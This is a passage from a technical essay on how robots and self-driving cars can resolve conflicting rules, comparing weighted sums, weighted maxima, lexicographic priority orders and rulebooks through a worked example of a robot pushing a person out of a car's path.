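| Three taps: 80 N for 0.1 s each | 3 | 0.3 s | 60 N | 18 N·s |

The shove is the mildest option when violations are measured by duration, the press is mildest by peak size, and the taps are mildest by size times duration. Counting violations ranks the taps worst and the other two equal. The right measure depends on what the rule is for. Peak size probably matters most if the rule protects people from injury, and duration matters more if it protects them from being herded about.

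Halder and colleagues show how a poor measure of violation misleads a planner. Two of their trajectories around a broken-down vehicle have the same peak violation because they stray equally far from the lane, although only one returns to it. Measuring only duration did worse. In a simulated junction where the car had to make way for an ambulance, a planner using this measure drove off the road and never came back. Under such a measure, steering halfway back scores no better than staying off the road. Their own measure combines the size of a violation with its remaining duration. Even a single rule can therefore need a weight, in this case to balance metres against seconds.

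Averages have a different weakness in that they can understate violations. If a trajectory misses one requirement by 100 and meets another by 0.1, one of the averages that Halder and colleagues tested gives a robustness of −50, half the size of the violation. Averaging over time also halves the measured severity of a brief shove if the planning horizon doubles.

### The weighted sum

If $v_i(\tau)$ is the violation measure of rule $i$ on trajectory $\tau$, and $w_i$ is the rule's weight, the total cost is

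$$C(\tau) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(\tau)$$

For the push, suppose violating rule 1 has a cost of 1 per newton of peak force above the limit, and violating rule 2 has a cost of $w$ per metre per second of impact speed.

| Option | Cost | Cost at $w = 10$ | Cost at $w = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $8w$ | 80 | 160 |
| Push | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Tackle | 380 | 380 | 380 |

Pushing beats waiting only if $8w$ exceeds 130, that is, if $w > 16.25$. The robot never chooses the tackle when a push would do. The sum has an advantage over exception clauses and defeasible rules, because it needs no separate force limit or rule about tackles. It also makes a stricter ban harder to outweigh, as it should. If we double the cost of force, the threshold for $w$ rises to 32.5, and at $w = 20$ the robot waits.

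A weight of 20 means that one metre per second of impact speed is as bad as 20 newtons of excess force. This exchange rate has both good and bad consequences.

#### Slow cars and unlikely ones

At $w = 20$, the push costs as much as an impact at 130/20 = 6.5 metres per second. If the car is any slower, the robot lets it hit the person. Some threshold is desirable, because nobody should get a 150-newton shove to spare them a touch from a car that is rolling to a stop. But 6.5 metres per second is about 23 kilometres per hour, and a car at that speed can badly injure a pedestrian, so this threshold is too high. Lowering it to 2 metres per second takes a weight of 65. At that weight, even the tackle has a lower cost (380) than letting the 8-metre-per-second car hit the person (520), which seems right if there is no gentler way to save them.

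A weighted sum can include the probability that the car will hit the person, unlike the logics that ignored it. If that probability is $p$, waiting has an expected cost of $160p$ at $w = 20$, so the robot pushes only if $p$ is above 81%. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend calculating such indifference points and comparing them with the risks that people find acceptable, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

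Most people would want the robot to push even when the chance of impact is much lower than 81%. For it to push at a 10% chance, $w$ has to be 162.5. But then it would also push someone to spare them a bump that is sure to happen at 0.8 metres per second, which is slower than walking. No value of $w$ separates the two cases, because when cost is proportional to speed, a 10% chance of an impact at 8 metres per second has the same expected cost as a sure impact at 0.8. Making the cost proportional to the square of the speed helps. If $w$ is again set so that the robot pushes at a 10% chance of the 8-metre-per-second impact, it no longer pushes to prevent an impact below about 2.5 metres per second, even if that impact is sure to happen.

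#### Many small violations

Suppose we penalize the peak force of each contact separately. Seventeen contacts that each exceed the limit by 10 newtons add up to a penalty of 170, which is more than the 160 for the collision at $w = 20$. If the robot could stop the car only by jostling seventeen people on its way to a barrier, it would let the car hit the person. It would also do so if it had to jostle just four people and then push the person, since 40 for the jostling plus 130 for the push is also 170.

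Jostling should count for something, since otherwise the robot would have no reason to walk around a crowd. But the sum seems to give the wrong verdict here, even though the arithmetic is correct. None of the seventeen suffers anything close to being hit by a car, and it is hard to believe that their annoyance adds up to a reason to let that happen. The robot also knows whom the car will hit, which weakens any defense of the sum by analogy with speed limits, where we trade small delays for many people against a few deaths but spread the risk over everyone.

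Squaring the excess force makes this less likely. A 10-newton excess then costs 100 and the push costs 16,900, so matching one push takes 169 small contacts instead of 13. Enough small contacts will still match the push unless we cap their total cost or use a lexicographic order that compares collisions first.

### Choosing the weights

A weight that works in one situation can fail in another. At $w = 20$, the robot pushes someone if 150 newtons will move them. For a heavier person who needs 200 newtons, the push has a cost of 180, so the robot waits. Halder and colleagues say the main drawbacks of weights include this dependence on the scenario, how easily weights are misinterpreted, and the need to normalise units.

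Changing one rule's weight also changes how that rule trades off against every other rule. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) has an example from a different task, creating dangerous situations for testing simulated vehicles. Raising the weights of some terms led to more collisions with third parties and more departures from the permitted corridor.

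Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training driving systems with a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Most of the functions failed basic checks, such as whether the function gives a higher reward to the trajectory that people agree is better. They also warn against tuning a function by trial and error until the vehicle drives well, because nobody examines what else the changes do.

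In at least 13 of the publications, the reward function rewarded a way of driving instead of its results. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues follow the standard textbook advice to measure outcomes and leave the means to the planner. That advice casts doubt on the robot's rule 1, which forbids a type of act whatever its results. The weights cannot determine whether pushing people is bad only because it can injure them or is wrong in itself. The designer should penalise injuries in the first case, but the sum should include a penalty for force in the second.

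Normalising the units still requires someone to choose the scales, as it did with the exemption margin, and that choice sets the relative weights. Suppose we divide the excess force by 20 newtons and the impact speed by 1 metre per second, and weight the results equally. The cost of pushing is then 6.5 and the cost of waiting is 8, so the robot pushes. This is equivalent to setting $w$ to 20. If we divide the speed by 10 metres per second instead, the cost of waiting falls to 0.8 and the robot waits. Knox and colleagues propose money as the common unit, which at least states the exchange rates in terms that outsiders can check.

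#### Learning the weights from people

Another reply is to learn the weights. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) write in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* that researchers in human-robot interaction commonly model what users want as a weighted sum and estimate the weights from demonstrations, choices or criticism. Suppose a user says the robot should push when the car is going 8 metres per second but not when it is going 3. The first answer implies that $w$ is above 16.25, and the second implies that it is below 43.3. More questions would narrow the range.

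Software can also reset the weights for each situation. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives a car's current weights, a description of the scenario and any request from the user, and sets each weight to a whole number from 0 to 10. This addresses the problem of weights that suit only one scenario. It also matters whose wishes count, because a passenger in a hurry should not be able to lower the weight on a pedestrian's safety. This matters for learned weights too, since the robot's owner and the person it might push could give very different answers.

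### Compromises that no weights can reach

Suppose the robot can also nudge the person with a force of 100 newtons, after which the car clips them at only 4 metres per second.

| Option | Excess force | Impact speed | Weighted sum | Larger of the two weighted terms at $w = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 N | 8 m/s | $8w$ | 160 |
| Nudge | 80 N | 4 m/s | $80 + 4w$ | 80 |
| Push | 130 N | 0 m/s | 130 | 130 |

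The nudge is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other option does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. But no weight $w$ makes it the best option, because it beats waiting only if $w$ is above 20 and beats pushing only if $w$ is below 12.5.

We can see why by plotting the options with excess force on one axis and impact speed on the other. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line outwards from the origin until it first touches an option, and the weights set the line's slope. The nudge lies beyond the line joining "wait" and "push", as seen from the origin, so the sliding line always reaches one of those two first. Mathematicians call such a set of trade-offs non-convex. Wilde and colleagues find the same problem in a very simple task, planning a path that is short but keeps its distance from two obstacles. No weights will produce certain good intermediate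 paths.

They recommend minimising the largest weighted term instead of the sum, with a small extra term to break ties. With suitable weights, this method can select any Pareto-optimal option. In the example, it selects the nudge for any $w$ between 10 and 32.5. The drawback is that the smaller terms hardly matter, so if a push has a weighted term of 130, adding a second violation with a term of 100 barely changes the total.

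A weighted maximum can also be slower to compute. For planners that search a network of waypoints, Wilde and colleagues prove that minimising it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, whereas a weighted sum gives an ordinary shortest-path problem. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the computation by a factor of 10 to 100 with a search that repeatedly removes a stretch of the path and replans it. The paper also proves that, with $n$ objectives and the same weights, the largest term of the path the weighted sum selects is at most $n$ times the smallest possible. At $w = 20$ the sum selects the push, whose largest term is 130 against 80 for the nudge, which is within the factor of 2. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*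 (2026) postpones the choice with a planner that keeps a set of Pareto-optimal trajectories in one search, without fixing any weights.

This doesn't matter to someone who trades force against impact at a constant rate, because by their own standard another option is always better than the nudge. They should even prefer a coin toss between waiting and pushing, which has the same expected impact as the nudge, 4 metres per second, and an expected excess force of only 65 newtons. But few people would want a robot to toss a coin over whether a car hits someone at full speed, and a frail person might well prefer the nudge. If that person trained the robot, their answers would imply that $w$ is both above 20 and below 12.5, so learning the weights doesn't help if the formula has the wrong shape.

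### Weighted norms when outcomes are uncertain

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, apply weights to norms written in LTL. Their robot acts in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. If the norms conflict, the probability of satisfying all of them may be zero whatever the robot does, so maximising that probability cannot tell a good policy from a terrible one. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm for a while at a cost. The method has four steps:

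1. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a set of internal states that keeps track of the formula as new labels arrive. For "always, no push", the automaton has one state for "no push so far" and a dead end that it enters after the first push.
2. At every time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, the automaton stays where it is, and the robot incurs the norm's weight.
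3. The program combines the states of the world with the states of all the automata, and finds the regions where the robot can remain for ever while satisfying every formula, apart from the suspended steps.
4. It then calculates which actions lead to such a region, and keep to it, at the lowest expected cost.

The cost of a violation is the norm's weight, added up over the steps where the norm is suspended. Each step counts 1% less than the one before, which keeps the total finite even if a violation never ends. As the robot acts, it also reconsiders at which past steps to treat the norm as suspended, so it can recover from bad luck.

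In plain LTL, a single push makes "always, no push" permanently false. If the robot suspends the norm during the push, the automaton never enters the dead-end state, and the ban applies again at the next step. But this approach measures violations by duration, so a 400-newton tackle gets the same penalty as a 150-newton push that lasts as long, unless someone adds separate norms for different levels of force.

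Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who wanders between them. The norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt people who are talking (5), not to get damaged (200), and not to injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000).

- With only the cleaning norm, the robot cleaned for as long as it could and then stopped to recharge. A short suspension is cheaper than running out of power and never cleaning again.
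- A puddle would damage the robot but evaporate in three steps. Waiting cost 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, against 200 for vacuuming it up, so the robot waited and cleaned up any mess in the other room meanwhile.
- Broken glass would injure the person, who had a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring it for one step cost 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuumed up the glass and accepted the damage, at a cost of 200.
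- In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person, who was probably on the phone. Interrupting the call and then leaving the glass on the floor for ever cost about 104, so the robot did that.

The first three results are sensible. The last depends on the discount, which limits the cost of a permanently dirty floor to 100. If each step counted only 0.5% less than the one before, the limit would be 200, the warning would have a cost of about 204, and vacuuming would have a lower cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

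Since a weight of 200 is 0.5% of a weight of 40,000, the robot would accept a one-off risk of just under 0.5% of injuring someone to avoid damaging itself. The method also requires all the probabilities in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending for every ordinary action.

### A price for pushing

A more basic objection is that assigning a cost to a violation turns the prohibition into a charge. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, distinguish two functions of sanctions. A library fine can be a charge, which compensates the library and makes the late return acceptable to it. Other sanctions are deterrents, which rely on self-interest to make people comply.

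A planner that minimises weighted costs will break a rule whenever the gain outweighs the cost of the violation. Suppose a delivery robot's planner gains 150 points for arriving on time, someone is blocking the way, and a push costs 130. The robot pushes them, for a net gain of 20 points. Nobody who forbids pushing means to allow it whenever the gain exceeds 130 points. Raising the cost to 1,000 would prevent this particular push, but the robot would still push someone if the gain were more than 1,000.

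If a violation had infinite cost, no gain could outweigh it, but the agent also couldn't carry out the rescue. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare removing an action to putting up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park. The bollards protect visitors, but they also block the ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack. Bench-Capon and Modgil also object that sanctions discourage violations that ought to happen. That is less of a problem here, since on Ross's view the duty not to push should still count against a justified push. They propose that the agent reason about the values behind the norms, such as safety and progress, using a ranking drawn from sources like court decisions.

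The best reply to the price objection is to keep rewards out of the sum. Kasenberg and Scheutz let another algorithm pursue goals or rewards, but the norms take priority. Only the need to avoid a worse violation can then justify a push, so a delivery bonus cannot. The number expresses how serious one violation is compared with another, and any account of outweighed duties needs some such comparison. Counting the cost also does not settle the matter, as paying the library's charge does for a reader. The planner can keep a record of the 130 so that someone can explain the push or compensate the person.

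But this works only if designers are careful about what they call a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's list includes cleaning the floor, which is just the robot's job. If punctual delivery were a norm with a weight of 1 per second, any delay of more than 130 seconds would justify a shove. To prevent that, someone has to decide that lateness can never justify pushing people. No positive weight on lateness can express this, because a long enough delay will outweigh any fixed cost for a shove.

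## Priority orders over rules

If no delay can justify pushing someone, we can rank the rule against pushing above the rule against being late, and use the lower rule only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. To compare two trajectories, we start with the most important rule and go down the list until we reach one that the trajectories violate to different degrees. The trajectory that violates that rule less is better.

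| Option | Impact speed (rule 2) | Excess force (rule 1) | Place with rule 2 first | Place with rule 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 m/s | 0 N | 3 | 1 |
| Push | 0 m/s | 130 N | 1 | 2 |
| Tackle | 0 m/s | 380 N | 2 | 3 |

If rule 2 ranks first, pushing and tackling tie because the car misses in both cases, and rule 1 then breaks the tie in favour of pushing. If rule 1 ranks first, the robot waits, no matter how fast the car is going.

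A lexicographic order compares force only with force and speed only with speed, so it needs no exchange rate between the two, and the choice of units makes no difference. But it also rules out compromises such as the nudge, which has 80 newtons of excess force and an impact at 4 metres per second. The nudge loses to the push if rule 2 comes first and to waiting if rule 1 does.

### Rulebooks

Often no one can justify a complete ranking of the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible structure, the rulebook, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

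A rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how much each trajectory violates it. A yes-or-no speed limit would be a poor rule, because once a car had exceeded 45 kilometres per hour, even for a moment, slowing down would not reduce the violation. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Their framework treats no problem as infeasible, so even if every option is terrible, the car looks for the least bad one.

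The rules also have a priority relation, which is a preorder. Of any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may rank equally, or they may not be ranked against each other. For example, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks avoiding collisions above using turn signals correctly, but does not rank the safety of property against respecting lane direction.

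The ranking of rules determines an order on trajectories. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule $r'$ that $x$ violates less:

$$\text{if } r(x) > r(y), \text{ then } r'(x) < r'(y) \text{ for some } r' > r$$

*Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) explains that an improvement in a higher rule has to compensate for any increased violation of a lower one. If all the rules are in a single ranking, this is the lexicographic order. If rules 1 and 2 are unranked relative to each other, pushing is still better than tackling, because it is gentler and the car misses either way. Waiting and pushing remain unranked, because each is worse on one rule and no improvement in a higher rule compensates for it.

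Censi and colleagues describe a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule for short paths ranks lowest. The rules for lane keeping and clearance are in between and are not ranked against each other.

| Trajectory | Does the obstacle block it? | Does it cross the lane boundary? | Does it come too close to the obstacle? | Path length |
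|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Trajectory a ranks below all the others because it violates the highest rule, blockage. Trajectory c ranks above d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Trajectories b and c are unranked relative to each other. Trajectory b comes too close to the obstacle, while c crosses the lane boundary. Only blockage ranks above the rules they violate, and they tie on it. Trajectory b is shorter, but doing better on a lower rule cannot make up for violating a higher one. Trajectories b and d are unranked for the same reasons.

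The gap is deliberate, because Censi and colleagues want a specification to leave engineers free wherever the details don't matter. The details may well matter here, since this is almost the dilemma from Singapore's driving handbooks. The order from best to worst is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance ranks above lane keeping. When the researchers tried both rankings on nuTonomy's research car, the first produced a path that squeezed past a stationary vehicle within the lane, and the second produced one that crossed the boundary. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, instead require any two rules to be either ranked or equal, which suits a controller that relaxes the least important rules first.

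### Refining a rulebook

Censi and colleagues define three operations for filling such gaps step by step:

- *Priority refinement* ranks two rules that nobody had ranked.
- *Aggregation* merges equally ranked rules into one, for instance by adding up their violation measures with positive weights. Until someone merges them, equally ranked rules work just like unranked ones. The merged measure must increase whenever either of the originals does. A plain weighted maximum fails this test because it ignores changes in the smaller term, but the tie-breaking term that Wilde and colleagues add to it solves the problem.
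- *Augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that if $x$ was strictly better than $y$ before any of these operations, it is still strictly better afterwards. In the case of augmentation, some existing rule favours $x$ and ranks above the new rule, so the new rule can only break ties.

With this guarantee, a government could fix a short rulebook and let manufacturers add the rest without undoing it. But adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom can change which option the rulebook prefers. Suppose a rulebook contains only rule 1 and punctuality, so that waiting beats pushing. Someone then realises that the robot may have to rescue people. If they add rule 2 above rule 1, pushing beats waiting. If they add it without ranking it against rule 1, neither option beats the other. Exceptions that people discover late usually require adding a rule somewhere other than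 the bottom, so the theorem usually does not cover them.

#### Ranking collisions by fault

A rulebook can also distinguish violations by who is responsible for them. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres away, moving slowly towards it. One is in the opposite lane, and the other is driving against the traffic in the car's own lane. The car brakes at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it would need about 13 metres to stop and cannot avoid a collision.

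A car meets a vehicle driving the wrong way in its lane. Under a single rule against collisions, with violations measured by impact speed, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gives it more distance to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault priority over avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. The car now stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

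Under this order, a scrape that is the car's fault is worse than a fatal crash that is not. The order would also make the robot wrongly wait if the driver would be at fault for hitting the person and the robot's owner would be at fault for breaking the person's wrist.

### Small differences in a higher rule

Under strict priority, any difference in how badly a higher rule is violated, however small, overrides every rule below it. With rule 2 first, the robot will tackle someone with 400 newtons of force to keep them from being touched by a car rolling at 0.1 metres per second, if nothing gentler works. Multiplying the penalty for force by a thousand would not change this, so strict priority does not behave like one duty outweighing another.

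Exact ties are rare for continuous quantities, except at zero. Many trajectories involve no collision at all and so tie at zero, which is why lower rules often matter. But if every option involves some impact, a difference in predicted impact speed of a thousandth of a metre per second can settle the choice, although no sensor is that accurate. The problem gets worse when outcomes are uncertain and almost every action slightly changes the chance of a collision. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) adapts rulebooks to this setting.

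#### Treating close values as ties

An obvious remedy is to treat nearly equal values as ties. Suppose impact speeds count as equal if they differ by no more than 0.5 metres per second, and the robot has three options:

| Option | Impact speed | Force |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m/s | 400 N |
| B | 0.4 m/s | 200 N |
| C | 0.8 m/s | 0 N |

A and B tie on speed, so B wins because it uses less force. B and C also tie on speed, and C wins for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.8 metres per second, so A wins. Each option loses to one of the others, so none is best. If a planner compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair it compares first. Starting with A and B leads to C, B and C to A, and A and C to B.

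Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes the same kind of cycle. An employer picks the more intelligent of two job applicants, but if their IQ scores are within three points of each other, the employer picks the more experienced one. Tversky also tested for such cycles with five gambles. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. He selected eight students who had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, and six of them chose in cycles. They mostly took the bigger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart.

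*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamines Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is no unambiguous evidence that people or animals have cyclical preferences. Even if people avoid such cycles, a planner that applies the tolerance exactly will encounter them.

We can avoid the cycle by sorting impact speeds into fixed intervals, from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1 and so on, and treating all speeds in the same interval as equal. A and B then tie on speed, C falls into the next interval, and the order is B, A, C. No cycle can occur because each option has a definite interval number and the robot compares these numbers lexicographically.

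But small changes near the border between two intervals can now change the order. If the estimated speed for B rises by 0.11 metres per second, from 0.4 to 0.51, B moves into the same interval as C and ranks below it on force. The order becomes A, C, B, so B drops from first place to last and the robot uses 400 newtons instead of 200.

### Why a single score is not enough

Many planning and learning algorithms minimise a single number. In general, no single number can represent a lexicographic order on continuous quantities. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954, as Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, recounts. For the robot, with rule 2 first, a proof goes like this:

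1. Suppose there is a score that is lower for better outcomes.
2. Take any impact speed. At that speed, no excess force is better than an excess of 100 newtons, so the two outcomes have different scores, with a gap between them.
3. Take a higher speed. Both outcomes at the higher speed are worse than both outcomes at the lower one, so the whole gap for the higher speed lies above the gap for the lower speed. Gaps for different speeds therefore never overlap.
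4. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so we can assign each speed a fraction of its own.
5. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 8 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

The solution is to keep several scores and compare them in order. The economist John Chipman showed in 1960 that an ordered set of scores can represent any preference that is complete and free of cycles. Mandler points out that a lexicographic order on $n$ quantities needs only $n$ scores, and argues that such an order is therefore simpler than economists tend to assume.

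Computers round numbers, so a single score can work in practice. If speeds come in steps of 0.1 metres per second and the excess force is never more than 1,000 newtons, a weighted sum gives the same order as ranking rule 2 first, as long as $w$ is above 10,000. At that weight, an impact at 1 metre per second counts as worse than an excess force of 10,000 newtons. Few people would accept this exchange rate, and strict priority implies an even more extreme one.

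*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving systems, gives each trajectory a single score based only on whether it violates each rule. A rule with $m$ lower-ranked rules has a weight of $2^m$. If the rules form a single ranking, the weights from the bottom up are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so violating one rule is always worse than violating all the lower ones together.

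### Testing rulebooks against human judgement

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested how well a rulebook matches people's views of reasonable driving. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios with a total of 576 ways of driving through them. Annotators watched two videos of a car driving through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. The 65 annotators, who all had more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, compared 1,682 pairs and made 40,560 judgements. The researchers combined these into one verdict for each pair. Experts had written the 14-rule rulebook without seeing the data.

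The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked and matched the human verdict on 78.9% of the rest. To compare it with other models on all the pairs, the researchers ranked those 118 with a small decision tree trained on the data.

| Model | Agreement with the human verdict |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% |
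| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The logistic regression, a weighted sum of violations with weights learned from the data, did about as well overall as the rulebook's strict priorities. This is a good result for the rulebook, which was not fitted to the data. However, on pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed, the logistic regression matched them 90.4% of the time and the rulebook with decision tree 86.8%.

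Strict priority can produce a bad ranking. In one pair, the car either came much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the first as better because it places driving on the correct side above keeping a safe distance, but all 14 annotators preferred the second. In another pair, the car hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, as did 29 of 34 annotators, but the logistic regression and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The models' mistake is much worse than the rulebook's, and Helou and colleagues argue that in this respect the rulebook is better than even the most accurate model.

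One proposal is to ignore violations of a higher-priority rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. This does not create a cycle in the ranking, because the threshold applies to each trajectory separately and not to the difference between two. As with any fixed cutoff, two trajectories with nearly equal violations are treated differently if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

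The data cover only sunny weather and include no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users do not react to the car. About 14% of the pairs include a collision, but it was not always clear from the videos whether one had happened.

Chang and colleagues later tested a different rulebook on the same judgements. They sorted 19 rules into seven groups and ranked the groups, leaving out progress and passenger comfort for this test. With one fixed order, the rulebook matched people's judgements on 80.9% of pairs. They then looked for the best order in each scenario, always keeping the most safety-critical rules on top, and agreement rose to about 86%. They appear to have scored each order on the same judgements they used to choose it, so this is an upper limit on what reordering these groups can achieve. The 86% figure is also slightly higher than the median annotator's agreement,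 so there may be little left to explain.

The way they measured violations also affected the results. When they checked only whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs and its accuracy fell by two percentage points.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method for finding an ordered list of reward functions that fits people's choices as closely as possible, even if the choices are inconsistent. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues instead take the priorities of the traffic rules as given and learn a person's driving preferences within them. In a pilot study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, their method captured preferences about as well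 as existing methods and did better when safety was taken into account.

### Who should set the order

Even if researchers can learn a priority order from people's judgements, someone still has to decide whether cars should follow it. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. Manufacturers would decide the rest. Censi and colleagues regard all the priorities as open for discussion except putting human safety at the top.

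The nuTonomy software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals". With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs to compare. The researchers expect to sort the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups.

Their division of labour seems right, but regulators would also have to specify how to measure violations of the most important rules. If a manufacturer could decide how hard an impact must be to count as a collision, it could change the car's behaviour without changing the priority order. The debate should also include people outside the vehicle. Helou and colleagues' annotators were all experienced drivers, and pedestrians might have chosen differently.

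### When the right order depends on the context

A single order may not suit every situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty should rank progress above some road rules, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. In one scenario from the human data, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The fixed order favours changing lanes to get away from them, but most annotators wanted the car to keep its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The same difficulty arises with the robot, since rule 2 should come first for a fast car and rule 1 for a car that is barely rolling.

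A planner could switch priority orders when the context changes. *Context-Aware Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Systems* (2020) introduces a language in which a system has a primary and a secondary objective and switches between them when a condition on probabilities holds. Switching whole rulebooks this way is straightforward if the context is fixed before the robot acts. But if the robot's actions can change the context, two trajectories may fall under different orders, and neither order determines which trajectory is better.

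Splitting the rules avoids this problem because a single order covers every trajectory. For example, we could split rule 2 by impact speed and put rule 1 in the middle:

1. No impact at 2 metres per second or more.
2. No force above 20 newtons.
3. No impact below 2 metres per second.

The robot then pushes someone out of the way of the car moving at 8 metres per second, but doesn't push them to prevent a touch at 0.1 metres per second. The same method works for the ambulance if we split "drive on the correct side" into a rule for vehicles on emergency duty, which ranks below progress, and a rule for all other vehicles, which ranks above it. For the pedestrian scenario, Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause, much as Censi and colleagues split collisions by fault.

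Splitting can produce the compromise that strict priority ruled out. Suppose "no impact above 6 metres per second" ranks first and "no more than 100 newtons of excess force" ranks second, with everything else below. Waiting violates the first rule, pushing violates the second, and the nudge violates neither, so the robot nudges. But choosing the 6 metres per second and the 100 newtons requires someone to compare speed with force, just as setting an exchange rate would. The more finely we split the two rules, the more the order resembles a weighted maximum, which judges each option by its worst weighted violation.

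Splitting also makes ranking more work. Nineteen rules make 171 pairs, and splitting each rule in two raises that to 703. As with exception clauses, the robot needs sensors or predictions to tell which version of a rule applies. Unlike the three refining operations, splitting a rule can reverse a rulebook's earlier verdicts, so regulators could not leave the splitting of the most important rules to manufacturers.

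## Planning the trajectory that violates the rules least

After someone chooses weights or a priority order, a planner still has to find the best trajectory. The robot beside the road has three options, but real machines have far more. A vehicle that picks one of six combinations of steering and acceleration at each of 15 steps has about 470 billion possible sequences.

The planner starts with a model of motion, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, a known starting state $x_0$ and limits on the inputs $u_k$. It also has $N$ rules in order of importance, with violation measures $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The problem is to find inputs whose trajectory $\tau$ minimises the list

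$$\bigl(v_1(\tau),\, v_2(\tau),\, \dots,\, v_N(\tau)\bigr)$$

in lexicographic order. With weights instead of an order, the planner minimises the weighted sum of the violations.

The textbook method for the lexicographic version handles the rules one at a time, in order of importance. It minimises the violation of the first rule, then minimises the violation of the second among the trajectories that achieve that minimum, and so on. This takes $N$ optimisations for $N$ rules, each with more constraints than the last, so researchers have looked for faster methods.

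### Automata on a finite map

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, model the world as a finite set of states, the possible moves between them, and the labels that are true in each state. Each rule is an LTL formula with a reward, and the planner looks for an infinite path that maximizes the total reward of the formulas it satisfies. If the rewards are powers of two, the total reproduces a lexicographic order, as Chang and colleagues' weights do.

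Suppose the robot's map has four states:

- *Start*: the robot is next to the person, and a car is coming.
- *Hit*: the robot has waited, and the car hits the person.
- *Push*: the robot pushes the person.
- *Door*: the robot is at the door where it delivers parcels.

From *start*, the robot can move to *hit* or *push*, and both lead to *door*. From *door*, it can stay where it is or go back and push the person again. The rules are $G \neg \mathit{hit}$ with a reward of 4, $G \neg \mathit{push}$ with a reward of 2, and $G F\, \mathit{door}$ with a reward of 1. The last rule means "always eventually at the door", so the robot has to keep coming back there.

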